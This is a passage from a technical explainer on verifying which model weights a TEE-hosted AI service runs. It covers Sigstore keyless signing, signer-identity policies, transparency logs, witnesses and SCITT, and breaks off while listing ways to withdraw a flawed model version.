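The reply includes the original request, so the verifier can check that a reply from a cache it doesn't trust matches what it asked for. If the verifier requested Heron's reference values and the cache returned a reply for Heron Mini, the verifier could see that the request in the reply differed from its own.

A verifier may prefer to ask one service that collects statements from AMD, Larkfield, the server's developer and others. Howard and colleagues call this service an aggregator and describe two ways to use it. Under shallow trust, the verifier accepts the aggregator's combined answer as authoritative. Under deep trust, the verifier also gets the suppliers' original statements and uses them to audit the answer.

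Under a policy that names Larkfield, shallow trust in effect makes the aggregator an approved signer for every model and piece of code it covers. Somebody who took over the aggregator could add altered weights under Heron's name. With deep trust, the verifier can check Larkfield's own signature on the manifest, so the aggregator can at worst leave something out. The clinic should therefore ask for the original statements, even though the replies may be larger.

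### Software for CoRIM

Veraison, a Linux Foundation project, has written CoRIM libraries in Go and Rust, a library that carries out the appraisal phases, and a command-line tool for creating, signing and checking manifests. According to Birkholz and colleagues, the software is at the alpha stage and follows version 6 of the draft. Larkfield could experiment with it, but would have to test whether manifests written to version 12 work with it.

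Fioccola (2026) raised the same concern in January in *draft-ietf-rats-corim-09 early Opsdir review*. Reviewing version 9 for the IETF's operations group, Fioccola asked for a section on how organisations would deploy and manage CoRIM, including compatibility problems between versions. Version 12 still has no such section, but one of its comparison rules limits the danger by requiring a verifier to treat a condition as unmatched if it contains a field the verifier doesn't recognise. An outdated verifier would then fail to confirm a genuine release of Heron, which would interrupt the clinic's service but wouldn't let unapproved weights through.

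## How can the approved signer be an account or workflow instead of a key?

A policy that lists Larkfield's public key is safe only while Larkfield protects the matching private key, possibly for years. With keyless signing, Larkfield's signing tool makes a new key for each release and discards it after signing, so Larkfield has no long-lived key to protect. The clinic's policy instead names the account or automated workflow that requested the signature. Sigstore runs a public keyless signing service, which OMS can use to sign model weights.

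### Signing version 4

Keyless signing depends on OpenID Connect (OIDC), the protocol behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. An identity provider, such as Google, checks a user's login and issues a signed token that another service can use to confirm who logged in. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues certificates in exchange for these tokens.

Suppose a Larkfield employee signs Heron 4 using the shared address heron-release@larkfield.example. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* and Sigstore's *Spec*, which covers client software, describe these steps:

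1. The employee logs in. The identity provider returns a token with the address, the provider's name and an expiry time. The token also specifies Sigstore as its audience, so a token meant for another website won't work.
2. The signing tool generates a key pair. It signs the identity in the token to prove that it holds the private key, then sends this proof to Fulcio with the public key and the token.
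3. Fulcio downloads the provider's public keys, verifies the token and checks the proof. It issues a certificate that links the new public key to the address and the provider, and records the certificate in a public log.
4. The tool signs the manifest of Heron's files with the private key.
5. The tool sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, which returns a signed receipt with the time.
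6. The tool discards the private key and saves the signature, certificate and receipt in the bundle.

The certificate expires after ten minutes, which is Sigstore's standard lifetime. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, signing tools such as Cosign keep the private key only in memory and never send it to Sigstore.

### Checking an expired certificate

Suppose Fulcio issued the ten-minute certificate at 10:00 on 2 March, and the tool signed the manifest at 10:03. When the clinic checks the signature in September, its verifier only needs to confirm that the certificate was valid at 10:03 on 2 March. A web browser, by contrast, would reject the certificate because it has expired. The ten-minute limit restricts when the key can make an acceptable signature, but a signature made in that time remains acceptable afterwards.

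The verifier therefore has to establish the time of signing first. It can get the time from Rekor's receipt or from a timestamp authority, a separate service that signs the current time together with a digest of the signature. The verifier then checks the certificate chain up to Fulcio's root as if the current time were 10:03. Next, it compares the identity and provider with the policy, confirms that the log entry is for this signature and certificate, and checks the signature on the manifest. Finally, as with any OMS signature, it compares the manifest with the files or digest that the server measured.

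A thief who found a copy of the temporary key in April could use it to sign the malicious weights, d5. The signature would be mathematically valid, but an honest timestamp service would date it to April, and the verifier would reject it.

This defence depends on the timestamp being correct. Sigstore's *Timestamps* warns that version 1 of Rekor takes the time from its own clock and that the recorded time could be changed without detection. Version 2 relies on a separate timestamp authority, but Sigstore plans to keep version 1 as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future. The clinic can guard against a false time by also requiring a timestamp from a separate authority and checking that the certificate was valid at both times.

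### The identity and its provider

The clinic's policy has to specify both an identity and the provider that vouched for it:

```
identity:  heron-release@larkfield.example
provider:  https://accounts.google.com
```

Fulcio accepts email addresses from several providers, including Google, Microsoft and GitHub. If the clinic left out the second line, a mistake or break-in at any of them could let somebody else sign as Larkfield, even if Larkfield had never used that provider.

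The identity can be a person's email address, a role address that several people share, or an automated workflow:

| Identity | Example | What the signature shows | When the policy needs an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | ana@larkfield.example | Somebody logged in as Ana | Ana changes jobs |
| Shared role | Granite.Preview@ibm.com | Somebody logged in to the role account | IBM retires the address |
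| Workflow | larkfield/heron-release, sign.yml, main branch | This file ran on this branch | Larkfield renames the repository, file or branch |

A person's address shows who is responsible, but ties the policy to one employee. IBM instead uses the role address in the table to sign the weights of its Granite models, with its own login service as the provider. Users don't have to change their policies when IBM's staff changes, but the signature doesn't show which employee signed. Only IBM's internal records could identify the signer.

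A workflow is a script that a build platform runs after some event, such as a new release. GitHub, which hosts code repositories and runs workflows, can give each running job an OIDC token, so nobody has to log in. The certificate then contains an identity in this form:

`https://github.com/larkfield/heron-release/.github/workflows/sign.yml@refs/heads/main`

The identity includes the organisation, repository, workflow file and branch. Sigstore also defines certificate fields for the source commit, the event that started the workflow, and whether the job ran on the platform's machines or the customer's. A policy could use the last field to reject a signature made on a computer in Larkfield's office.

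These details reveal more about code than about weights. A workflow can build server code from the commit that the certificate identifies, so a reviewer can inspect that commit. But Heron's weights are trained for weeks on other machines, and the workflow might just download and sign the finished files. The clinic then learns which script signed the weights, but not where the script got them.

### Three rules for Larkfield

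Suppose five Larkfield employees can change the `heron-release` repository, and 200 can change at least one of the company's repositories. The clinic could match Larkfield's workflow with any of these rules, each combined with GitHub Actions, GitHub's workflow service, as the required provider:

```
exact workflow:
  https://github.com/larkfield/heron-release/
    .github/workflows/sign.yml@refs/heads/main

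whole organisation:
  ^https://github\.com/larkfield/.*@refs/heads/main$

loose pattern:
  github.com/larkfield
```

The first rule is one long string, split here to fit the page, that the identity must match exactly. In the second, `.*` stands for any text, and the symbols at each end require the pattern to cover the whole identity. The third matches if its text appears anywhere in the identity.

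| Rule | Who could produce an accepted model |
|---|---|
| Exact workflow | The five employees who can change `heron-release`, its administrators, and anyone who can make its workflow sign files of their choice |
| Whole organisation | Also any of the 200 employees who can put a workflow on the main branch of a Larkfield repository, such as the one for the company's website |
| Loose pattern | Also any stranger who opens a GitHub account called `larkfield-models` |

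The loose pattern fails because it doesn't require a slash after the company's name. The stranger doesn't have to break into anything, and GitHub and Fulcio would correctly certify the stranger's identity.

Organisation-wide rules are common in documentation. Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* gives a sample policy for container images that accepts any workflow on the main branch of any repository in one organisation. GitHub's *gh attestation verify* describes a command that can accept a whole organisation or require a specific repository, workflow or branch. A Tinfoil demonstration for code running in a TEE specified the repository and release workflow but not the branch. Anyone who could run an altered copy of that workflow on another branch could therefore produce an accepted signature.

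#### What the exact rule still allows

Even the exact rule gives only the workflow file's location, not its contents. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lets projects use the same GitHub tokens to upload releases. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that, by default, anybody who can commit freely to a repository can change when its publishing workflow runs. Someone could also replace the workflow with a different file of the same name. PyPI recommends requiring a second person to approve each run and limiting who can create release tags. Larkfield could do both, but Sigstore's list of certificate fields has none for such an approval, so the clinic would have to trust Larkfield's claim that each run was approved.

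The clinic could instead require a particular version of the workflow, because the certificate can include the digest of the commit that contains the workflow file. If `sign.yml` is in the same repository as Larkfield's other release files, this digest changes with every commit, and the clinic has to edit its policy almost as often as with digest pinning. Larkfield can avoid this by keeping the signing workflow in a separate repository that rarely changes and calling the workflow from `heron-release`.

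When a repository signs through a shared workflow, the certificate identifies that workflow as the signer. If the workflow is public, a stranger's repository may be able to call it too and get a certificate with the same signer. The policy must therefore also check the calling repository, which the certificate lists in a separate field.

The exact rule would also accept a new owner's workflow if Larkfield deleted its GitHub account and somebody else registered the name. PyPI prevents this for GitHub projects by checking the account's permanent number, according to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*. Fulcio's certificates have fields for the permanent numbers of the repository and its owner, but Sigstore's example OMS commands check only the identity and provider, so the clinic would have to add its own check of the owner's number.

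Finally, the software has to apply the rule. GitLab's *CVE-2025-29778* (2025) describes a bug that made Kyverno, a program that enforces policies in Kubernetes, ignore patterns for the identity and provider. It would accept a container image with a keyless signature from an unexpected signer. Docker's *GHSA-fx35-mq7g-6g98* reports that Cosign could skip its identity check for files with an older type of bundle. Versions 3.1.3 and 2.6.5 fix this flaw. Testing with signatures from the approved signer wouldn't reveal either bug, so the clinic should also test its verifier with a valid signature from the wrong account.

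### Whom the clinic now has to trust

Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains that a keyless signature shows only that the signer logged in with a certain identity at a certain time. The document also lists what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the system. Adding the repository and build platform gives the following list for Larkfield's workflow:

| Party | What it could do if dishonest or compromised |
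|---|---|
| Identity provider | Vouch for any account or workflow that it covers |
| Fulcio | Issue a certificate for any identity from any provider |
| Repository administrators | Give others access, remove the approval step or change the workflow |
| Build platform | Replace the files just before the workflow signs them |
| Rekor or the timestamp authority | Give a late signature an earlier time |
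| Holders of Sigstore's root keys | Replace the keys that verifiers trust for Fulcio and the logs |

For a GitHub workflow, GitHub is both the identity provider and the build platform. If employees sign with their email addresses instead, the identity provider is the service that checks their login. Sigstore's own login service, Dex, may sit between that provider and Fulcio, and then the clinic has to trust Dex as well.

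A false timestamp is useful only to somebody who also has an expired certificate and its key. A takeover of Fulcio is much worse, because the attacker could sign as Larkfield without compromising any Larkfield account. Sigstore publishes its logs so that identity owners can notice certificates they didn't request, but this works only if somebody monitors the logs.

Sigstore protects the root keys by dividing them among five keyholders from different companies and universities. One keyholder therefore can't replace Fulcio's key alone.

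### A workflow or one guarded key?

Larkfield could instead keep one signing key in a hardware device, which the OMS tool supports, and store the device in a safe. Only people who can use the device could sign, and the clinic would need just one public key to check the signature. An outage at GitHub or Sigstore couldn't delay a release. Google's Confidential Space doesn't accept keyless signatures on container images, but it could also use this type of signer for code.

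The main weakness of the guarded key is its long life. A thief who copies it from a backup can sign models for years. When Larkfield replaces the key, all 40 relying parties have to edit their policies. Keyless signing avoids both problems, because a stolen temporary key is useless after ten minutes unless the thief also obtains a false timestamp, and the policy doesn't contain the key.

But keyless signing still depends on long-lived secrets, such as an administrator's GitHub password and Fulcio's certificate-signing key. Larkfield controls the password but not the key. PyPI describes keyless signing as a trade in which users trust a certificate authority in return for keys that are harder to misuse. Websites make the same trade when they rely on certificate authorities for encrypted connections.

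It is also unclear how much work keyless signing saves. In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied about 3,900 GitHub discussions of five sets of signing tools, including Sigstore, from November 2021 to November 2025. Users often reported trouble with command-line tools, policies and configuration, and verification. Total reports fell substantially in several repositories but rose for one of the five, OpenPubKey. Kalu and colleagues conclude that these tools reduce the work of managing keys but move complexity into policy and verification. The study had no comparison group of tools with long-lived keys, so it can't show which approach causes more mistakes overall. Still, a policy mistake is serious here, as the loose pattern shows.

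A guarded key is a reasonable choice for Heron's weights because Larkfield signs only 12 releases a year and can bring two employees together each time. Keyless signing makes more sense for a company that releases server code every week from an automated workflow, because the workflow would otherwise need access to a long-lived key, giving an attacker more chances to steal or misuse it.

### Private instances for unreleased models

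Signing with the public service can reveal a model before its launch. The public logs contain the certificate, the signature and a digest, so a competitor who searched them for Larkfield could learn that it had signed something from a repository called `heron-5-medical`. Sigstore recently changed version 2 of Rekor so that clients no longer send it the whole signed envelope, which for OMS includes the list of file names, but the public service still uses version 1 by default.

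A publisher can avoid this disclosure by running its own copies of Fulcio and the logs. The OMS tool accepts a configuration file with the private services' addresses and public keys, and the verifier has to use the same settings. IBM's published command for Granite names IBM's own identity provider but doesn't include such a file, and otherwise relies on Sigstore's public service.

GitHub uses Sigstore's public service for signatures from public repositories and its own private Sigstore instance for those from private ones. According to Teleport, GitHub's instance replaces Rekor with a timestamp authority. The verifier can still confirm when the workflow signed, but it has no public record of the signature. A policy that requires a log entry, like the clinic's, would reject the signature.

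If Larkfield runs the certificate authority itself, the clinic no longer has to trust Sigstore's. But anybody who controls Larkfield's authority can issue a certificate for any workflow or employee, so the clinic again relies on one long-lived Larkfield key. The workflow name in the certificate is then useful for Larkfield's internal records but gives the clinic little extra protection against Larkfield.

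The clinic also has to limit what the private authority can approve. In Teleport's policy format, a policy with several trusted roots accepts certificates from any of them. If the clinic put Larkfield's root and another publisher's root in one policy, the policy would accept a certificate from Larkfield's authority that named the other publisher's workflow. The clinic can prevent this by using a separate policy for each publisher, containing only that publisher's root.

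### Checking a signature offline

An attestation verifier may run on a closed network, or its owner may not want an outage at Sigstore to stop the service. It can check a keyless signature without contacting Sigstore if it has:

- the digest of the weights, from the evidence
- the bundle, which contains the signed manifest, the certificate, and the log receipt or timestamp
- a trusted-root file with the public keys of Fulcio, the logs and any timestamp authorities
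- the identity and provider that the policy requires

The hosting company can supply the bundle, since it can't forge one. The trusted-root file needs the same protection as a list of signers. If a loader inside the TEE checks the signature, the measured code should include either the file itself or a root key that the loader uses to verify the file.

The verifier's key file can also go out of date. If Sigstore replaced Fulcio's key after a break-in, a verifier with an old file would still trust the stolen key. GitHub recommends downloading a new file whenever an offline system imports new signed material. Sigstore distributes its keys through The Update Framework (TUF), which lets verifiers detect outdated files. A loader in a TEE can check an expired certificate without an accurate clock because it uses the time of signing, but it needs the current time to tell whether its key file is out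 of date. If the host controls the loader's clock, it could make an old file look current.

### A service that accepts a workflow's signature

Tinfoil already uses this kind of policy to decide which attested code its clients will accept. Its verifier uses Sigstore to match the code in a TEE to a release on GitHub (Tinfoil, December 2025). For each release, a GitHub workflow calculates the expected measurements, gets a certificate from Fulcio, and signs the measurements.

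Before sending a prompt, Tinfoil's client software checks that the signature comes from the expected repository. It then compares the signed measurements with those in the hardware's evidence. A beta feature also lets users require a particular release or pin the digest of its deployment file. If they specify only the repository, the client can accept an older release as long as its proof of freshness is current.

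The client checks the router's code this way, and the router checks each model server in a similar way. According to Tinfoil, the router uses the latest release from the repository assigned to the requested model. It repeats the check periodically and stops sending requests to a server whose attestation has expired. Each release commits to the model's weights, so the signature covers them too.

The client verifies the signatures itself, so it can fetch the bundle and certificates through Tinfoil's caches without trusting the caches. It must still trust GitHub, Sigstore, and the people who can change Tinfoil's repositories. A signature from the right workflow doesn't prove that the program matches its published source code, so Tinfoil makes its virtual machine image reproducible.

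Calimero Network, which publishes software for TEEs, applies a similar rule before deployment. Its *Verification & Measurement* describes a script that operators can use to check a release's signature, including whether it came from the expected release workflow on GitHub Actions. This protects operators from installing the wrong code, while Tinfoil's check runs on the user's side and also protects the user from the operator.

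## What does checking a transparency log add?

The clinic's verifier accepts an endorsement of Heron only if a transparency log contains it. A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which anyone can check that an entry exists and that the operator has removed nothing. The thief who signed the malicious weights, d5, can still log an endorsement of them, but then Larkfield can find it. Without the requirement, the thief could show the endorsement to one hospital, and nobody else might ever see it.

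### How three hashes prove that an entry exists

A log can hold millions of entries, and a verifier shouldn't have to download them all to check one. Most logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, in which each digest above the bottom row covers the two digests below it. Suppose a small log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and entry 5 is Larkfield's endorsement of version 4. The log hashes each entry to get h0 to h7, then combines the digests in pairs:

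```
h01 = H(h0 || h1)       h0123 = H(h01 || h23)
h23 = H(h2 || h3)       h4567 = H(h45 || h67)
h45 = H(h4 || h5)
h67 = H(h6 || h7)       root  = H(h0123 || h4567)
```

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed tree head commits the operator to all eight entries and their order. (Real logs also put one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of pairs of digests, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.)

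The clinic's verifier has the endorsement, so it can compute h5 itself. It needs only three more digests, h4, h67 and h0123, to reach the root:

```
h45   = H(h4 || h5)
h4567 = H(h45 || h67)
root  = H(h0123 || h4567)
```

If the result equals the root in the signed tree head, and the operator's signature is valid, the endorsement is in the log. The three digests are called an inclusion proof. If the host presented an endorsement that wasn't in the log, the first line would give a different h45, and the final root wouldn't match the signed one. To find other digests that led back to the signed root, the host would have to break the hash function.

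Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof. A log with a billion entries (about 2^30) therefore needs 30 digests, or 960 bytes with SHA-256, which is small enough to store beside the signature. The proof and the signed tree head together make a receipt, which a verifier can check offline if it has the log's public key. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample receipt for entry 7 of an eight-entry tree. The receipt's three digests correspond to h6, h45 and h0123.

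The verifier also has to confirm that the log entry is for the right artifact. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* describes a flaw in Cosign before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 that made it accept a crafted bundle whose log entry was unrelated to the file. With that flaw, the thief could have attached someone else's log entry to the endorsement of d5 and left no public trace.

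### How the operator proves that nothing has disappeared

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in one version of the tree, but it doesn't show that later versions will still contain it. To check a later version, somebody has to keep the old tree head and ask the operator for a consistency proof, which shows that the new log begins with exactly the old entries.

Suppose Larkfield saved the tree head when the log had six entries and its root was H(h0123 || h45). The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends h0123, h45 and h67. Larkfield combines the first two digests to get the old root, then uses all three to get the new one. If the operator had deleted or altered entry 2 in the meantime, h0123 would have changed, and no set of digests could produce both roots.

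The clinic's verifier may never run this consistency check, because it receives a tree head only when it appraises a machine. Birkholz and colleagues require receipts to support inclusion proofs but leave consistency proofs optional. In practice, programs called monitors follow the log over time and run the check.

### How a log can show different histories

A dishonest operator could keep two copies of the log that share entries 0 to 4 but differ at entry 5, which is the thief's endorsement of d5 in one copy and something harmless in the other. The operator shows the first copy to the clinic and the second to Larkfield's monitor. Every inclusion proof and consistency proof succeeds because each copy is a valid log on its own. This attack is called a split view, or equivocation in Birkholz and colleagues' terminology.

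Larkfield and the clinic could expose the attack by comparing tree heads. Two heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove the fraud, since the operator signed both. But a clinic and a publisher have no particular reason to exchange tree heads. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* suggests that monitors share what they see with one another, a practice called gossip, and that witnesses add their own signatures.

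A witness is an independent party that stores the latest tree head it has signed. It signs a new one only after receiving a valid consistency proof, so an honest witness will never sign two conflicting histories. Suppose the clinic and Larkfield's monitor each require signatures from four of the same five witnesses. To show them different histories, the operator would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If the clinic and the monitor each required only three signatures, one dishonest witness would be enough.

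Witness signatures can also show that a tree head is recent. According to pkg.go.dev's documentation for a Go library, each signature includes a timestamp, and witnesses re-sign only the latest tree they have seen. This limits how long an operator can keep showing someone an old version of the log.

Requiring entries in several independent logs is another defence, but the software has to count the logs correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a bug in sigstore-go, a library that checks Sigstore signatures. Before version 1.2.0, the library could count several entries from one log as if they came from different logs, so one compromised log could satisfy a policy that required two or more logs.

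### What happens when the thief logs d5

The clinic's check still passes for d5 even when the log is honest and the software works. The thief has a valid Larkfield signature, submits the endorsement, and receives a genuine receipt. Inclusion proves that the log published the statement and that the operator can't remove it without risking detection. It doesn't show that the weights are safe or that anyone has looked at the entry.

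Detection depends on Larkfield monitoring the log for new entries under its key or account. A monitor can compare the digests in those entries with Larkfield's internal list of releases. If Larkfield has made four releases but the log has five such entries, somebody should investigate the extra one. An outsider could make the same comparison only if Larkfield published its list of releases somewhere the thief couldn't edit.

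Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on rekor-monitor, a program that does this for Sigstore's log, Rekor. The company points out that a break-in usually leaves other traces, such as build records, but an attacker can hide those and somebody has to notice them. The program comes with a GitHub workflow, so anyone with a repository can run a monitor. Larkfield should also run at least one copy outside GitHub, because a thief who controlled Larkfield's GitHub account could turn the workflow off before signing d5.

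#### Why monitoring was impractical on Rekor's first version

NVIDIA found that a publisher may be unable to monitor the log for uses of its own identity, even if it tries. Its *Rekor v2 Signing* concerns a software tool called AICR, not model weights. A workflow signs AICR's releases, so there is no email address or lasting public key to search for. Version 1 of the Rekor log has no search by workflow, so NVIDIA had to scan every entry anyone had submitted. The scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew.

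Version 2 serves entries in bundles of 256, and NVIDIA reports that reading them is about a hundred times faster. A single process can now keep up, which is why NVIDIA moved its signing to version 2.

The thief chooses where to log d5, so moving the genuine signatures isn't enough. Verifiers that support version 2 usually still accept version 1, so if Larkfield monitored only the new log, the thief could use the old one. The clinic should therefore accept entries only from logs that Larkfield says it monitors.

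Rekor version 1 can be searched by email address, so Larkfield would find a signature by heron-release@larkfield.example more easily than one made under its workflow's identity. But Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* calls that search a best-effort service, so an empty result doesn't prove that no entry exists.

#### Waiting before accepting a new entry

The log doesn't by itself give anyone time to react. The thief could log d5 at 10:00 and have a clinic using it at 10:01. In *Transparency has value*, deeglaze similarly complains that a customer's virtual machine may restart on a new, properly signed version of the cloud provider's firmware that nobody announced. deeglaze wants providers to publish the source code and measurements well before they deploy a release.

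The clinic could enforce such a delay by accepting only entries that are at least seven days old. Larkfield would then have a week to notice d5 before the clinic sent it any records. A genuine fix would also take a week to reach the clinic, so the rule suits weights that change monthly better than server code that needs urgent patches.

### When the publisher is the attacker

Larkfield's own monitor doesn't help if Larkfield itself signs altered weights for one targeted customer, perhaps under legal pressure. Larkfield must still publish the endorsement in the log, where an outside auditor might notice an extra version. The auditor can download and test the weights if they are open, but sees only a digest if they are secret.

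Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose a partial remedy for server code that would also work for weights. A log can refuse an entry unless the provider has placed the material in escrow. If Larkfield had to deposit each version of Heron with an independent organisation, an auditor could later examine the exact weights behind a suspicious entry. The auditor would still need a reason to examine them and permission to do so.

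### Rekor, SCITT and the Code Transparency Service

Logs differ in what they check before adding an entry and in how they prevent the operator from rewriting it. These differences matter for d5 because a log with strict entry rules can sometimes reject a bad endorsement.

#### Rekor

Rekor checks that a signature is valid but doesn't evaluate what the signer approved. Rekor version 2, which Sigstore released in October 2025, stores the log's tree as tiles, fixed pieces that an ordinary file server can deliver. It starts a new log each year so that no log grows without limit. A submission takes a few seconds because the log adds entries in batches. The response includes the inclusion proof, and Sigstore tells publishers to keep it with the signature because version 2 no longer supports looking up an entry by its digest.

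When Sigstore released version 2 of its log, it expected to make that version the default and eventually close version 1. It kept version 1 as the default because version 2 breaks some client software, and the move to quantum-resistant signatures will break some again. Waiting may spare users one disruption. Version 2.0.1 of the log software added witnessing in November 2025. The clinic benefits from witnesses only if its verifier requires their signatures.

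#### SCITT

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is the IETF's design for a log that any organisation can run, published in June 2026 as RFC 9943. The log service authenticates whoever submits a statement, checks the issuer's signature against a list of trust anchors, and applies its registration policy. It then adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt.

The operator can add any requirement to the registration policy beyond the signature check. Larkfield's industry might run a service that accepts endorsements only from known model publishers and would reject Pennick's endorsement of Heron. The operator must also put the policy and the trust anchors in the log, and the service must apply the latest version. Auditors can therefore repeat every decision and see from the log whether the operator has relaxed the rules.

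Every statement names an issuer and a subject. If Larkfield always uses the same subject for Heron, a relying party can collect all of Larkfield's statements about the model. Their order in the log may differ from the order in which they were signed, unless the policy guarantees otherwise.

The same statement can go into several logs and carry a receipt from each. Birkholz and colleagues let a relying party check one receipt that it trusts and skip the issuer's signature, because the log service has already checked it. The clinic shouldn't skip the signature, because anyone who took over the log could then approve weights in Larkfield's name without Larkfield's key.

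#### The Code Transparency Service

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues designed the Code Transparency Service specifically for confidential computing, using early drafts of SCITT. Two of its designers also helped write RFC 9943. Although its name refers to code, the service lets a model provider register a claim about a new version of its model.

The log runs in TEEs. Several SGX enclaves keep copies of the ledger and agree on each entry, and a group of member organisations votes on changes to the rules. A user can attest the log's code just as the clinic attests Heron's server. Someone who broke the enclaves could issue false receipts, but an auditor with a copy of the ledger could replay it and expose the fraud. The cloud provider could also cut off access to the ledger, so the designers recommend keeping copies elsewhere.

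Registration policies here are small programs. A policy could require the SVN to rise with each release, or require a supporting claim from another party. Suppose Larkfield registered a policy requiring every Heron endorsement to have a second claim from an outside laboratory. The thief could still sign d5 but couldn't get a receipt without deceiving the laboratory too.

The 2023 prototype registered 1,550 claims a second and produced 5,100 receipts a second on each processor thread. At that registration rate, it could handle about 134 million claims a day. Larkfield makes 12 releases a year, so speed is no obstacle to logging models.

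| | Rekor | SCITT service | Code Transparency Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Sigstore's public log | A standard that any operator can implement | Microsoft's 2023 prototype |
| Checks before an entry | Valid signature | Signature, trust anchor and the operator's policy | The same, with programmable policies |
| Main defence against rewriting | Monitors, and witnesses in version 2 | Depends on the log structure, plus auditors | Attested enclaves that must agree, plus auditors |
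| Result for d5 | Accepts it | Accepts it unless the policy needs more than Larkfield's signature | Accepts it unless the policy needs more than Larkfield's signature |

deeglaze considers the Code Transparency Service remarkably similar to Sigstore, and for a bare signature that is fair. The difference appears when a policy asks for supporting evidence, which Rekor leaves to each verifier.

### Endorsements that expire

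Google's Oak project, which builds software for TEEs, logs endorsements that expire. In *Binary Transparency via Endorsements*, Binder describes an endorsement as an in-toto statement about a program, which the developer signs before recording the signature in Rekor. A verifier checks the signature, the log entry and the dates. If Google stops renewing an endorsement, verifiers reject it once it expires, even though its log entry remains.

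Binder also calls for the claims to be falsifiable, meaning there is a clear way to prove them wrong. A claim that a program came from particular source code qualifies, because somebody can rebuild the program and compare digests, but "this model is safe" does not. A claim that a 4-bit weights file is an honest conversion of Heron 4 qualifies if Larkfield publishes everything needed to repeat the conversion. If that claim proved false, the log would show who made it.

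### A chat service that requires logged measurements

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI models in TEEs, for example to summarise a user's messages. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's device checks the attested measurements against a third party's ledger and refuses to connect if they aren't in it.

Cloudflare, a network company independent of Meta, keeps the log. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), an audit that Meta commissioned, gives TEE images and hashes of the model's prompts as examples of what the log records. Logging the prompts makes sense because a new prompt could change every summary even if the code and weights stayed the same. Neither example includes weights, but digests of the weights could be logged in the same way.

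Meta's arrangement also makes it hard to aim an attack at one person. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* explains that the load balancer, which picks a server for each request, doesn't know who sent it. An attacker who wanted one user's messages would have to put malicious code on many servers, and the code's measurement would have to appear in Cloudflare's log.

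Apple has a similar rule for Private Cloud Compute, which runs models too large for its phones. Willison's *11th June 2024* (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that attest to "publicly listed software". Apple also promised to release the software image of every production build, so researchers can inspect the program behind each log entry instead of seeing only its digest. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* extends the service to Google Cloud, where Apple doesn't own the machines.

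In both services, one company writes the software, signs it and operates the service. The log mainly protects users against that company and anyone who breaks into it. Larkfield's customers also have to guard against the hosting company, but the device-side check would work the same way for them.

### What a log entry reveals about an unreleased model

An entry in a public log can reveal a good deal about a model, although it doesn't contain the weights and nobody can work them out from the digest. Besides the repository name in a workflow's certificate, the entry includes a time, so a burst of signatures from Larkfield might suggest that a launch is close. Someone who later obtained a leaked copy of the weights could hash it and compare the result with the logged digest to confirm that the copy was genuine.

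Keyless signing with a personal account also publishes the employee's email address. Sigstore demonstrated this by searching for one developer's address, which returned 112 entries. Searching has since become easier, because *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) introduced a copy of Rekor's public log in BigQuery, Google's database service. A competitor could search it for Larkfield's entries as easily as Larkfield could.

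Larkfield can reduce the leak by signing from a role account and a repository with an uninformative name. SCITT also lets Larkfield sign a digest of the statement instead of the statement itself, which hides the model's name and version until Larkfield publishes them. The timing and the signer's identity remain visible.

A private log hides the entries from competitors, but also from outsiders who might have noticed d5, so only Larkfield and those it admits can check them. If Larkfield runs the log, it can also rewrite entries or show each customer a different version. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. New features and enhancements* describes a monitor that runs beside a private Rekor log and checks that the log remains append-only. The monitor would detect changes to old entries caused by a fault or an intruder, but customers would still have to trust Larkfield to run it and report what it found.

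Outside witnesses can fill part of that gap without seeing any secrets, because tree heads and consistency proofs contain only digests and entry counts. If the clinic required witness signatures on the tree heads of Larkfield's private log, it would know that Larkfield wasn't showing it a separate history. The clinic still couldn't tell whether the log contained endorsements that Larkfield had never meant to sign.

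Larkfield can use both a private and a public log for a model that will launch later, because SCITT allows the same signed statement to be added to a second log. Larkfield could register Heron 5 privately while a few partners test it, then submit the endorsement to a public log on launch day. The partners' verifiers would accept the private log for Heron 5 only, while the clinic's verifier would require a public entry for every model.

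## How is one bad model version withdrawn while its signer stays trusted?

A log makes each endorsement of Heron public but can't revoke it. The signature and log entry for the flawed version 2 remain valid, and the hosting company still has the files. If somebody there restores an old backup, or an attacker reinstalls version 2 to exploit the flaw, the service can run that version again with genuine evidence and a genuine endorsement.

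Larkfield could prevent this by replacing its signing key and re-signing the good versions, but then all 40 relying parties would have to edit their policies to withdraw one version.

### Rollback and freeze

TUF, the update framework that Sigstore uses to distribute its keys, names two attacks that matter here. According to TUF's *Security*, in a rollback attack the attacker supplies files older than those the client has already seen. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying files the client already knows, so the client never learns about newer ones. Heron's host would carry out a rollback by loading version 2 after version 3, and a freeze by withholding the notice that Larkfield has withdrawn version 2.

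A verifier can detect an old notice if it stores the number of the newest one it has seen. This doesn't help against a freeze, because the verifier never receives a newer notice. It also doesn't help a loader inside the TEE that has just restarted, because the host controls the disk and can restore an old copy of whatever the loader saved. In these cases the old approval has to expire on its own. TUF's general principle is that trust "should expire if it is not renewed".

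### Four ways to withdraw version 2

Larkfield and the clinic could use any of these methods:

- **Deny-list.** Larkfield signs a list of withdrawn digests, and the verifier rejects anything on it.
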